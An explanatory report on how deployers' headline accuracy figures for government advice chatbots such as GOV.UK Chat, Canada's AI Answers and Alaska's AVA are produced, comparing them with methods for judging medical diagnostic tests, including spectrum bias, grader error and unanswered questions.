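# What a deployer's reported accuracy figure for an advice chatbot measures

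## What does a figure such as "90 percent accurate" state?

Public bodies and companies run chatbots that answer people's questions about tax, benefits, law and health, and they often publish a single percentage for how many of the answers are right. This report calls that percentage the headline figure, and calls the organisation that offers the chatbot the deployer, whether or not it built the underlying language model. A headline figure of 90 percent means that someone checked a set of answers and marked nine in ten of them correct. How closely the figure matches the chatbot's accuracy for the people who use it depends on which questions the set contained, what the checker accepted as correct, how the deployer picked the answers to check and how often the checker was mistaken.

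GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website. Its deployer, the Government Digital Service (GDS), runs the site. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, a blog post of 16 March 2026 about two public pilots, GDS wrote that the chatbot's accuracy had risen from 76 percent, "our earliest benchmark", to 90 percent "across all topics". In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people with a test version of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

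Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and the answers that failed often addressed only part of the question. For the web pilot, the team scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand. For the app study, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that government guidance covers. GDS said its scores were in line with "industry benchmarks" and higher than those of widely used consumer assistants on government questions. It named neither the benchmarks nor the assistants, so readers need outside tests to check the comparison.

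### What GDS left out

The Government Digital Service (GDS) did not say which answers the 90 percent is based on. It would mean that about 976 of 1,084 answers passed in the web sample, or about 1,204 of 1,338 in the app sample. GDS may also have pooled the two samples, or used a prepared test set instead of questions from the public. It has such test sets, and its developer tool *govuk-chat-evaluation* runs a list of user inputs through the chatbot and compares the results with the expected outputs. The app pilot is the most likely source because GDS called 90 percent its "latest figure", but this is a guess.

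It is also unknown how much of the grading was automated. *DSIT*, the Government Digital Service's (GDS) official public record of the tool from October 2025, describes two kinds of grading. LLM judges, which are large language models that mark another system's answers, scored the chatbot while developers tried out changes. Structured manual evaluations produced the "performance estimates" that the team gave to colleagues and stakeholders. By that description, the 90 percent figure would come from human graders. But in March GDS credited experts and automated tools together, without giving proportions, and the split may have changed in the five months between.

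The Government Digital Service (GDS) also gave no date for the starting figure of 76 percent and did not describe the questions. The figure may come from the project's first large test, with 1,000 invited users in 2023. Experts assessed a sample of answers from that test for accuracy and completeness, but GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) gives no accuracy percentage and reports only that answers fell short of the level a site like GOV.UK demands. In the comments under GDS's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024), lead data scientist Matthew Gregory told a reader that the team had tried a language model as an evaluator but relied on domain experts. The experts' benchmark was a set of ideal questions and answers from GOV.UK's content designers.

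The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) very probably describes the web pilot. That chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and took only business questions, and specialists from the tax authority, HMRC, scored its accuracy. The app version ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and drew on all kinds of guidance. The model, the questions and the graders may all have differed between the 76 and 90 percent figures, so nobody outside the Government Digital Service can tell how much of the 14-point difference is improvement in the chatbot.

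In May 2026 the team's data scientists gave a longer account of the system in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). They described automated tests against known answers, expert review of conversation logs and live monitoring, and they listed six evaluation criteria:

- groundedness: the response keeps strictly to the GOV.UK content that the system retrieved
- relevance and answer rate: the response addresses the question, and the system deals correctly with questions outside its scope
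- factual accuracy: every fact checks out against GOV.UK sources
- factual completeness: the response includes all the necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
- reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content

The post gives no accuracy figure, no sample and no share of automated grading. It also makes "accurate" harder to define, because factual accuracy and factual completeness are separate criteria in the list, whereas in March an answer that covered half the question could fail as inaccurate. The 90 percent figure probably combines the two.

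Other official statements add little. The launch announcement, the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), reports that 7,800 people had asked more than 15,000 questions since a quiet release on 26 March. It claims "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, had told Parliament on 9 March that the chatbot was assessed through user testing and "independent evaluation". GDS's post a week later mentions no outside evaluator. In the trade press, Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* mentions the figure only briefly, repeating GDS's claim of "90% accuracy in tests".

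### Accuracy as a fraction

Behind any such percentage is a division:

accuracy = answers marked correct ÷ answers marked

The denominator affects an accuracy figure more than it appears to. A person's problem is counted in it only after passing through seven steps, and some problems drop out at each one. GOV.UK Chat's published design illustrates these steps.

1. Need. Someone has a problem that official guidance might settle. GOV.UK Chat is available only in the app, so people without a smartphone drop out here, along with those who ring the department instead.
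2. Asked. The person puts the problem into words, which may be vague or leave out the detail that matters.
3. Let through. The system rejects any question that contains what looks like a phone number, an email address or a card number. A language model then sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, and a filter blocks harmful ones.
4. Answered. The system searches about 100,000 pages for relevant passages and a model writes an answer from them. Another filter checks the draft for tone, quality and any hint of personal advice, and can withhold it. GDS put the answer rate for in-scope questions at 88 percent.
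5. Selected. The team picks some of the answers for checking.
6. Graded. A grader, which may be a person or a program, marks each one.
7. Counted. The team decides what to do with doubtful cases and what the unit is: one answer, or a whole conversation.

An accuracy figure can change substantially depending on whether the deployer scores single answers or whole conversations. Suppose each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right and a user asks three questions in a row. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all three answers are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The deployer could honestly report that 90 percent of answers are right or that about 73 percent of three-question conversations are free of mistakes.

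Questions lost between the need for advice and the count distort the accuracy figure if hard questions are lost more often than easy ones, but not if the losses are random. In an invented example, a chatbot correctly answers 95 percent of 800 easy questions and half of 200 hard ones, for a total of 860 out of 1,000, or 86 percent. If half of the hard questions are lost before the count, the chatbot is right on 810 of the remaining 900, or 90 percent, even though it has not improved.

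The 1,084 hand-scored pairs in GOV.UK Chat's web pilot cover under 5 percent of the questions users asked. The 1,338 questions in the app study are half of the total. GDS has not published how it chose either group.

### How medicine judges a test

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same difficulty and have a worked-out way of handling it. They give a group of people the test under study, which they call the index test, and then establish by the best available method who really has the disease. That second method is the reference standard: whatever the study takes as the truth. The results go into a table with two rows and two columns. Here is one with invented numbers for 1,000 people, 100 of them ill:

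| | Ill, by the reference standard | Well, by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 90 |
| Test negative | 10 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, here 810 of 900. Both are 90 percent, and so is overall accuracy, since the test is right about 900 of 1,000 people. A worthless test that comes out negative for everybody would also be 90 percent accurate, because it would be right about all 900 healthy people, but it would miss all 100 ill people and so have a sensitivity of zero. Medical studies therefore report the two rates separately.

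The table is correct only if the reference standard is always right. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, point out that such standards are rare, so some people are put in the wrong column because of an error in the standard rather than the test. The choice of patients also affects measured accuracy. In one study they cite, emergency clinicians used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. The researchers enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70 percent. Studies that enrolled patients less strictly had reported 100 percent, possibly because they left out difficult or ambiguous cases.

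Reviewers can use a standard checklist, QUADAS-2, to decide how far to trust a study of this kind. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *QUADAS-2*, which has more than 12,000 citations. The checklist divides a study into four areas: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. In each area, reviewers answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to a few set questions and then rate the risk of bias. Together, the four areas cover all seven steps from need to count. *The Quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Wright, 2015) reprints the form.

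| QUADAS-2 area | A question on the form, reworded | Steps for a chatbot | What GDS has published on GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the study take patients at random or in sequence? | Need, asked, let through | Numbers of users and questions, and the filters in outline |
| Index test | Did the testers work without knowing the true result? | Answered | The design of the system, but not which version scored 90 percent |
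| Reference standard | Is the standard likely to classify cases correctly? | Graded | The rule for "accurate", but no error rate for the graders |
| Flow and timing | Did all patients get the same reference standard? | Selected, counted | Two sample sizes, with experts and automated tools in unknown proportions |

A reviewer filling in the form for the 90 percent figure in the March post would have to write "unclear" for most of it. The post discloses too little to judge the testing, which may have been sound.

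The University of Bristol now recommends a newer version, QUADAS-3, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) published in February. They renamed some areas and replaced "flow and timing" with "analysis". They also moved the judgement from the whole study to each estimate in it. This suits headline figures well, because GDS's pilots could be good research even if the 90 percent is a poor guide, or the reverse.

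### The chatbot as the test, or the grader as the test

There are two ways to apply the medical scheme to chatbots. The more obvious one treats the chatbot as the index test. The question takes the place of the patient, the chatbot's answer is the test result, and the official guidance, or an ideal answer based on it, is the reference standard. QUADAS-2 fits this version well, but the two-by-two table works only for yes-or-no questions. For questions like "Am I entitled to this benefit?", a tester could fill all four cells with true and false yeses and noes. "How can I apply for free childcare?", an example from GDS's post, has no positive or negative answer, so the tester can only count right and wrong answers and cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity.

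The other way treats the grader as the index test. Now the answer is the patient, and the condition to detect is correctness. The reference standard is some more thorough check, such as a panel of specialists with time to read the underlying rules. All four cells have a meaning again:

| | Answer truly correct | Answer truly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks it correct | Good answer passes | Bad answer slips through |
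| Grader marks it incorrect | Good answer fails | Grader catches bad answer |

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it marks correct, and its specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. The headline figure is the share of all answers that the grader marked correct, including any that were actually incorrect. Human graders need to be checked for errors just as LLM judges do, though deployers seldom think of them as having an error rate. The first scheme treats the scores that HMRC specialists gave GOV.UK Chat's answers in 2024 as the truth, while the second tests how accurate those scores were.

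### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A diagnostic result usually takes one of two values, but a chatbot's answer is one or more paragraphs long. It can be right in its first sentence and wrong in its third, and it can omit the one exception that applies to the user.

An answer can also be graded claim by claim. One such measure, in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, compares the claims in an answer with those in a reference text. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer contains. If the reference makes six claims and the chatbot makes five, four of which match, precision is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent, and recall is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent. The same answer fails under a rule that passes only answers with no faults. GDS used LLM judges to measure factual precision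 and recall during development, but the March figure came from a stricter pass-or-fail rule, so the two sets of scores are not interchangeable.

For medical tests, Pavlou and colleagues recommend adding a third row to the table for indeterminate results, such as a scan too blurred to read. A deployer could add a similar row for partly right answers, and readers would learn more from it than from a single percentage. However, a radiologist can see that a scan is blurred and order another, while an answer with a missing exception looks complete to the reader. GOV.UK Chat also gives partial answers on purpose when the guidance doesn't fully cover a question. It acknowledges the limit, but a user may not take that in.

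A single fraction also gives every fault the same weight. The medical table counts missed illnesses and false alarms separately, so doctors can decide which they fear more. A chatbot's accuracy figure counts all wrong answers together, so a misstated tax deadline counts as much as an omitted detail that the user did not need.

Finally, whether an answer is correct can depend on who asked, whereas whether a patient has a blood clot does not. Free childcare works differently in England and in Scotland, so the same reply to the same question may be right for a parent in one country and wrong for a parent in the other. A grader who has only the typed words cannot tell which parent asked.

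## Which questions was the chatbot tested on?

Every chatbot answers some kinds of question better than others, so its headline figure applies to users only if the tested questions resemble theirs. Medical tests have the same problem. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that clinical studies can misrepresent a test if they include too narrow a range of people with and without the disease (recounted in Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). A test looks better than it is when researchers try it only on the plainly ill and the plainly healthy, because almost any test can tell those two groups apart. Doctors mostly order tests for people in between. Researchers call this distortion spectrum bias, and it arises whenever they try a test on cases easier or harder than those it will be used for.

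Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett give the example of carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Researchers found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer, while healthy people had much lower levels. Other teams then tested patients with earlier cancers and patients with other gut diseases. The test's accuracy "plummeted", and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening.

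Usher-Smith and her co-authors explain the mechanism. Doctors diagnose many diseases when a measurement, such as blood sugar for diabetes, passes a certain threshold. Every measurement contains some error, which matters most for people close to the threshold, so a study with few such people will record few mistakes. In their invented example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent when researchers compare hospital patients who have infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72 percent and its specificity is 92 percent. If one in ten of a family doctor's patients with such symptoms has a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78 percent chance of infection according to the hospital figures, but a 50 percent chance according to the general population figures.

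Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect in 856 blood samples from a population study in the German district of Tirschenreuth. They compared several Covid antibody tests with a laboratory check of whether the blood could block the virus. Then they removed the 241 samples with borderline results on that check and recalculated the results. The sensitivity of one commercial test rose from 85 to 96 percent, and that of the team's own test from 89 to 98 percent. The best test had less room to improve and gained only 2 points. Without the borderline samples, the results were close to the manufacturers' published figures.

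For a chatbot, the borderline cases are questions that are vaguely worded, leave out a detail or involve two rules that interact. A test set without them will overstate the chatbot's accuracy, and a set built to be hard will understate it. Usher-Smith and her co-authors prefer the term "spectrum effect", because a result from a narrow group can be correct for that group. A figure for business questions may be right for business users but wrong for everyone else. Similarly, Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy for its detector of AI-written text, but the detector was only 53 percent accurate on general text.

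### How much design flaws change a result

Two teams have estimated the size of such distortions by comparing flawed and sound studies of the same medical tests. Lijmer and colleagues examined 184 studies in a 1999 paper in the medical journal JAMA. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of many studies on one test. Only one of the 487 studies had no design deficiency.

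Both teams used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. It is the odds that an ill person tests positive, divided by the odds that a healthy person does. A test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity has odds of 9 to 1 among the ill and 1 to 9 among the healthy, so its ratio is 9 ÷ 1/9, or 81. The relative diagnostic odds ratio then compares two groups of studies:

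relative diagnostic odds ratio = odds ratio in studies with the flaw ÷ odds ratio in studies without it

A value above 1 means that studies with the flaw report better results. The scale can make an effect look larger than it is. For example, a value of 3 would raise the ratio from 81 to 243, but this would overstate the test's sensitivity and specificity by only about 4 percentage points, putting each at about 94 percent.

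The table gives the values, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. The column for Lijmer's team follows the comparison in Pavlou and colleagues, and a dash marks a flaw for which they list no value.

| Feature of the study | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly ill patients compared with healthy people | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
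| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Patients not enrolled in sequence | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Data collected after the event | – | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | – | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |
| Test result formed part of the reference standard | – | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Cutoff for a positive result chosen after seeing the data | – | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) |
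| Assessors not blinded | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Only some results checked against the reference standard | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |

Comparing plainly ill patients with healthy people has the largest effect in both columns. The estimate from Lijmer's team is more reliable, because Rutjes and colleagues had only five studies with that design, and their interval runs from 0.6 to 37. The teams disagree about the effect of enrolling patients out of sequence. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that accuracy rises when researchers leave out complicated patients and falls when they leave out clear-cut ones because the reference standard is costly or invasive.

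Several suspected flaws showed no clear effect, including checking only some of the results, choosing the cutoff afterwards and letting the test result influence the reference standard. But checking only some results can raise sensitivity and lower specificity at the same time, which may leave the odds ratio unchanged. Rutjes and colleagues also warn that a flaw that makes no difference on average can still matter in one study.

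Deployers often do not describe their test questions, and the evidence is mixed on whether missing descriptions go with inflated results. Lijmer's team found better results in studies that did not describe their patients (1.4, with an interval of 1.1 to 1.7), but Rutjes and colleagues found no such inflation in the 167 studies that did not say how they had sampled patients (0.9, 0.6 to 1.3). A missing description is therefore a reason to withhold judgement about a figure rather than to assume that it is too high. These values also can't be used to correct a chatbot's figure, because open-ended questions don't produce the four cells that an odds ratio needs.

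### Canada's AI Answers

AI Answers is a chatbot for questions about Canadian federal services. It searches government websites, downloads the relevant pages and writes a short answer with one link. Its first public trial ran for 19 days in June and July 2025. The Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reported trial accuracy of 95 percent on English questions and 94 percent on French ones. Experts and staff from government departments had graded 800 questions together.

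People found the trial through a pop-up on the page where they sign in to their government accounts. The users were therefore people who had or wanted an account, were already online and were willing to try a chatbot. They asked 1,763 questions in 1,227 sessions. In the published breakdown, 42 percent of questions concerned immigration, 25 percent employment and pensions, and 22 percent the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. The counts behind those percentages imply a total of about 1,510, so about 250 questions are missing without explanation.

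The team also changed which questions the chatbot accepted during the trial. In June, 12 percent of questions were only one or two words long and needed clarification. From July, the system blocked very short questions and offered users advice on how to ask, or a search box instead. The team also cut the maximum length from 400 to 260 characters, because long questions were often confusing or contained attempts to manipulate the system. Both changes are sensible for a public service, but they removed some of the hardest questions from later testing. The 95 percent figure covers questions asked under both sets of rules, and the Canadian Digital Service did not publish separate figures for June and July.

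Another 8.4 percent of questions came in 19 other languages. Accuracy on these was lower, but the Canadian Digital Service did not say by how much, and the figures for English and French exclude them. Including them would probably change the overall figure little. If English and French answers together were 95 percent accurate and the rest only 80 percent, accuracy across all languages would still be about 94 percent, although the 80 percent figure would be the relevant one for a user who writes in Arabic or Punjabi.

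It is unclear how the team chose the 800 questions, or whether there were 800. A later post by the Canada.ca Experience Office, which covers three trials, repeats the number but also states that experts evaluated 13 percent of questions in the first trial, which would be about 229. The smaller number fits the post's overall figure of 30 percent of 7,851 questions evaluated across the three trials. Adding 229 to the 994 and 1,155 from the other two trials gives 2,378, or 30.3 percent. With 800 instead of 229, the share would be nearly 38 percent. The 800 may count something else, such as questions graded in preparation for the trial, but neither post explains it.

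Neither post describes how the test questions were selected. The team may have drawn them at random or relied on whichever departments could spare an expert. In the second case, those departments' topics would make up a larger share of the graded answers than of the questions people asked.

| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
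| Web pages with the invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Questions graded | 800 or about 229 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Reported accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |

The reported accuracy rose from trial to trial, but the rise is hard to interpret because the questions, the grading and the chatbot all changed. In the second trial, the team invited randomly selected visitors on a wider set of pages. The share of questions about the Canada Revenue Agency fell from 22 to 14 percent, and 462 questions were about AI Answers itself. The third trial moved to pages on employment insurance, public service pensions, Indian status, flu and measles. Its graded set included 174 answers that software had scored by comparing them with similar answers to similar questions. The team had also improved the search and translation, and the share of "golden" answers (fully correct and useful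 ones) had risen from 66 percent in the first trial to 80.5 percent in the second. This suggests that the chatbot improved, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

The FWD50 conference notice *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026) gives 96.7 percent as the chatbot's accuracy "across four public trials", but that was the result of the third trial alone. Pooling the graded answers from the first three trials gives between 95 and 96 percent, whichever number is right for the first trial. The difference is small, but a reader would take 96.7 percent to cover every mix of questions the chatbot had been tested on.

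Comparisons with other products need the same care. In the Canada School of Public Service talk *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), product manager Gil Côté said that ChatGPT had scored about 56 percent on a standard set of questions that people often ask on Canada.ca. His colleague put the accuracy of AI Answers above 90 percent. If that second figure came from the trials, the two systems answered different questions, which could explain part of the gap. Côté did not say what AI Answers scores on the standard set.

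### Alaska's AVA and the reuse of test questions

In January 2026, the Alaska state courts released the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. In NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the courts' administrative director, Stacey Marz, said it had to be "100% accurate" because people could suffer real harm by acting on a wrong answer.

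The project team wrote 91 test questions. Running them and having people review every answer took too long, so the team cut the list to 16. Court Leader’s Advantage (2026), a podcast about court administration, gives the final number as 15, but the short version of Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 16 entries, the number NBC News reported. The long version has 89 numbered entries instead of 91, and two questions appear twice word for word.

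The two lists measure different things. Six questions on the long list concern fishing permits or vessels, a common part of an Alaskan estate, and the short list has none. The long list also includes questions outside probate, such as "My husband hits me", which a grieving user might well type and which AVA should send elsewhere. A score on the 16 questions on the short list doesn't measure how AVA handles these. The long list can also distort the score, because three of its questions are about how to sell a dead parent's house, in nearly the same words, and a single weakness there would count three times.

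Jeannie Sato, who runs the courts' access to justice services, told NBC News that the 16 questions included complicated ones, basic ones that users might ask often, and some that AVA had earlier got wrong. Including past failures makes the list harder than everyday use, so AVA's score could be too low as a guide to its accuracy for users. But the score could also be too high, because AVA's answers were refined using the same questions. According to the podcast, team members put each question to AVA and graded the response, and then LawDroid, the company that built the chatbot, refined its answers. They repeated this several times before shortening the list.

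Developers can't measure a system's accuracy with the same questions they used to tune it. In an invented example, a chatbot gets 77 of 100 test questions right. Its developers study the 23 failures and fix each one, and on the next run it scores 100. Some fixes repaired a real fault, such as a missing page, and will help users with similar questions. Others only changed how the chatbot responds to one wording. If the fixes remove a third of the errors on new questions, accuracy for users rises from 77 to about 85 percent, an improvement of about 8 points rather than the 23 measured on the test set.

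Choosing the best of several versions of a chatbot by their scores on the same questions can inflate the reported score, even if nobody looks at individual questions. Suppose a team tests ten versions on the same 16 questions and keeps the best. If every version is 80 percent accurate and they make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one gets 15 or 16 right is 78 percent. The team will therefore probably report 94 percent or more for a version that is no better than the other nine. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same mistake in medicine, where researchers try several cutoffs for a positive result and report the one that worked best on their own patients. The usual remedy in medicine, which Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend, is to develop a test on one group of people and evaluate it on another.

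LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, expects to check AVA regularly as the underlying models change. Reusing the same 16 questions can help detect whether an update has broken something, since a drop in the score would be a clear warning. A perfect score, though, would show only that AVA can still answer 16 questions its developers already know well.

According to the Canada School of Public Service talk, AI Answers draws on previous questions and on "golden answers" that experts have approved. An approved answer can help when a user asks something an expert has already dealt with, and the accuracy figure should include that benefit. But if a grader's test set contains those same questions, the result measures how well the system reuses approved answers and is weak evidence of how well it answers new questions. The deployer could fix this by reporting accuracy separately for questions that have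 approved answers and for new ones.

### Adjusting for the question mix

When a deployer publishes accuracy by topic, readers can work out what the headline figure would be for a different question mix. They multiply the accuracy on each topic by that topic's share of the questions and add up the results:

overall accuracy = (share of topic 1 × accuracy on topic 1) + (share of topic 2 × accuracy on topic 2) + …

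Take a government chatbot that is right on 78 percent of tax questions and 95 percent of everything else. During the test, tax makes up 30 percent of questions:

0.30 × 78 + 0.70 × 95 = 23.4 + 66.5 = 89.9 percent

The deployer rounds this to 90. Then the filing deadline approaches and tax rises to 60 percent of questions:

0.60 × 78 + 0.40 × 95 = 46.8 + 38.0 = 84.8 percent

The chatbot is the same, but its users now get a wrong answer about 15 times in 100 instead of 10. With two topics, the change in overall accuracy equals the shift in share times the gap in accuracy between the topics, which here is 0.30 × 17 points, or 5.1 points. A shift in the question mix therefore changes the overall figure only if accuracy differs between topics, and that figure always stays within the range from the worst topic's accuracy to the best's.

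A change in the mix of questions can lower overall accuracy even when the chatbot improves on every topic. Suppose the developers raise accuracy from 78 to 80 percent on tax questions and from 95 to 96 percent on the rest, while tax grows from 30 to 60 percent of questions. Overall accuracy falls from 89.9 to 86.4 percent. Conversely, a deployer that opened its chatbot to easier topics could report higher accuracy even if the chatbot had not improved. GOV.UK Chat's move from business questions to all kinds of guidance could have shifted its figure in either direction.

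Reweighting also lets a deployer test rare topics properly. Einhauser and colleagues used the same approach with their blood samples. Of the 4,185 people with complete results, 432 had tested positive on at least one antibody test, and the team analysed nearly all of them. To save work, it analysed only 426 of the 3,753 who had tested negative on everything, and weighted each of those samples to represent about nine people. A deployer could likewise grade 200 answers on each of ten topics, even if one topic accounts for only 2 percent of use, and then weight each topic's results by its share of use.

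The method assumes that accuracy within a topic stays the same, but tax questions in filing season may be harder than those in autumn, or just different. It can't estimate accuracy on a topic that nobody tested. It also needs accuracy by topic and each topic's share of actual use, and deployers seldom publish either. The Canada.ca Experience Office published shares for its first two trials but no accuracy by topic. The shares for the second trial are doubtful, because the post gives 462 questions as 12 percent of the total and 309 as 14 percent.

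### Where test questions come from

A deployer can write its own questions, collect them from volunteers in a pilot or take them from the logs of a live service. It can also have software generate them. Bernier-Colborne, Gauthier and Vajjala (2026), in *Towards Custom AI Benchmarking for the Government of Canada*, are building a test set called CAN-Bench this way, from public government documents in English and French. The table lists the distortions each method is likely to introduce. These are mostly inferred from how the method works, because few deployers have measured them.

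| Source of questions | What it over-represents | What it under-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Problems that staff remember, official vocabulary | Vague wording, problems that never reach staff |
| Software, from documents | Facts that the guidance states plainly | Needs that the guidance doesn't cover |
| Pilot volunteers | People who like trying new technology, questions about the chatbot itself | People in a hurry, people who distrust chatbots |
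| Live logs | Frequent users, topics in season | Blocked questions, people who gave up or never asked |

Staff can write questions before a chatbot has any users, and they know which mistakes would do the most harm. Alaska's long list includes questions about an heir who is homeless and can't be found, and about a relative who may have been killed by someone named in the will. A random sample of a few hundred real questions might contain neither. But the list also includes "Nominations, who has the highest to lowest priority?", which is how a court clerk would put it but probably not how a bereaved son or daughter would.

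Volunteers ask questions in their own words, but very few people may volunteer. In the third trial of AI Answers, about 2 percent of visitors to the contact page followed the invitation when it appeared at the bottom of the screen. The average was 0.5 percent on the employment insurance pages and 0.03 to 0.04 percent on the health pages. Showing the invitation to visitors at random, as the team did in the second trial, makes the invited group representative of the page's visitors, but it doesn't make the few who accept representative.

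Live logs come closest to actual use, and they are the obvious source for the shares in the reweighting formula. But the chatbot's rules and users' past experience with it affect which questions the logs contain. AI Answers allows three questions in a conversation, so its logs contain no fourth question, though a confused user may need one. Follow-up questions were somewhat more likely to get a wrong answer in the third trial. Someone who gets a poor answer about a pension may also ring the pension office next time, and the logs will then contain fewer of the questions the chatbot handles badly.

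People who never asked the chatbot a question are missing. Some have no internet access or don't trust a chatbot with their problem. Others don't know they have a question, such as a widow who has never heard of the benefit she could claim. Deployers can find some of these people in other records, such as those of call centres or website feedback tools. Canada.ca's tool collects more than 3,000 comments a day from people using the site, many of whom did not find what they needed. Reaching the rest would take something like the study in Tirschenreuth, where researchers invited a random sample of 6,608 residents and 4,203 took part. A deployer could ask such a sample what problems they have had with tax or benefits in the past year, and put those problems to the chatbot.

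## What happens to the questions it does not answer?

If a deployer counts only the answers its chatbot gives, the reported accuracy rises when the chatbot withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, even though no user gets a better answer. To judge an accuracy figure, readers therefore also need the answer rate, the share of questions that receive an answer instead of a refusal, an error or a request to rephrase.

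In its March 2026 post on GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service put accuracy at 90 percent and the answer rate at 88 percent for "in-scope" questions, meaning those that government guidance covers. If the 90 percent applies only to questions that the chatbot answered, then:

share of in-scope questions answered accurately = 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79

On that reading, about 79 percent of in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 percent got an inaccurate one and 12 percent got none.

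It is unclear from the post whether this reading is right. If both figures describe the same questions, GDS cannot have counted every unanswered one as a failure, because accuracy could then be no higher than 88 percent. GDS may have counted some refusals as accurate, in which case the share of in-scope questions with an accurate answer is between 78 and 88 percent. The two figures may instead come from different sets of questions, in which case multiplying them gives only a rough estimate.

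GDS also decides which questions are in scope. Suppose a chatbot answers 880 of 1,000 in-scope questions. If its deployer reclassifies half of the 120 unanswered ones as requests for personal advice, which the chatbot isn't meant to give, the answer rate rises from 88 to 94 percent (880 of 940) without any user getting more help. In the app pilot, GDS reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions out of 2,670. If those were all the in-scope questions, half of what people typed was out of scope, and about 40 percent of everything they typed got an accurate answer. The out-of-scope half would include greetings and attempts to trick the chatbot, so scoring it on everything typed would be harsh, but that half would also include questions from people with a real problem, such as those who told GDS that they wanted an adviser with access to their records.

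### Inconclusive results in medicine

Medical researchers can give inconclusive results a third row in the two-by-two table, as Pavlou and colleagues recommend. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, a guide published in the BMJ in 2013, explain how to report such results. Their example is a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, in 747 patients who might have had bladder cancer. The middle row holds the inconclusive scans:

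| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Without the middle row, the scan is right for 627 of 636 patients, or 99 percent. Those 627 are 84 percent of all 747 patients. Shinkins and colleagues call this 84 percent the "effectiveness", and they call the share of patients with a conclusive result, here 85 percent, the "test yield". Effectiveness is the yield multiplied by the accuracy, the same calculation that gives 79 percent for GOV.UK Chat.

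Shinkins and colleagues drew on 22 reviews covering 1,156 diagnostic studies and found that only 35 percent of the studies adequately reported whether they had any inconclusive results. They advise researchers to publish the number of inconclusive results, split by whether the patient had the disease, and to give a second accuracy figure that includes these results if the main one leaves them out. They also distinguish tests that went wrong, such as a contaminated urine sample, from tests that worked but gave no clear result. A chatbot's server error is like the contaminated sample, since the user can try again. A refusal for lack of confidence is like the unclear result, and asking again will probably produce another refusal.

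How to count inconclusive results depends on what happens to the patient next. In the bladder study, someone with an inconclusive scan would need an examination with a camera, just like someone with a positive scan, so the guide counts both as positive. The chance that a patient with a positive result has cancer then falls from 99 to 58 percent.

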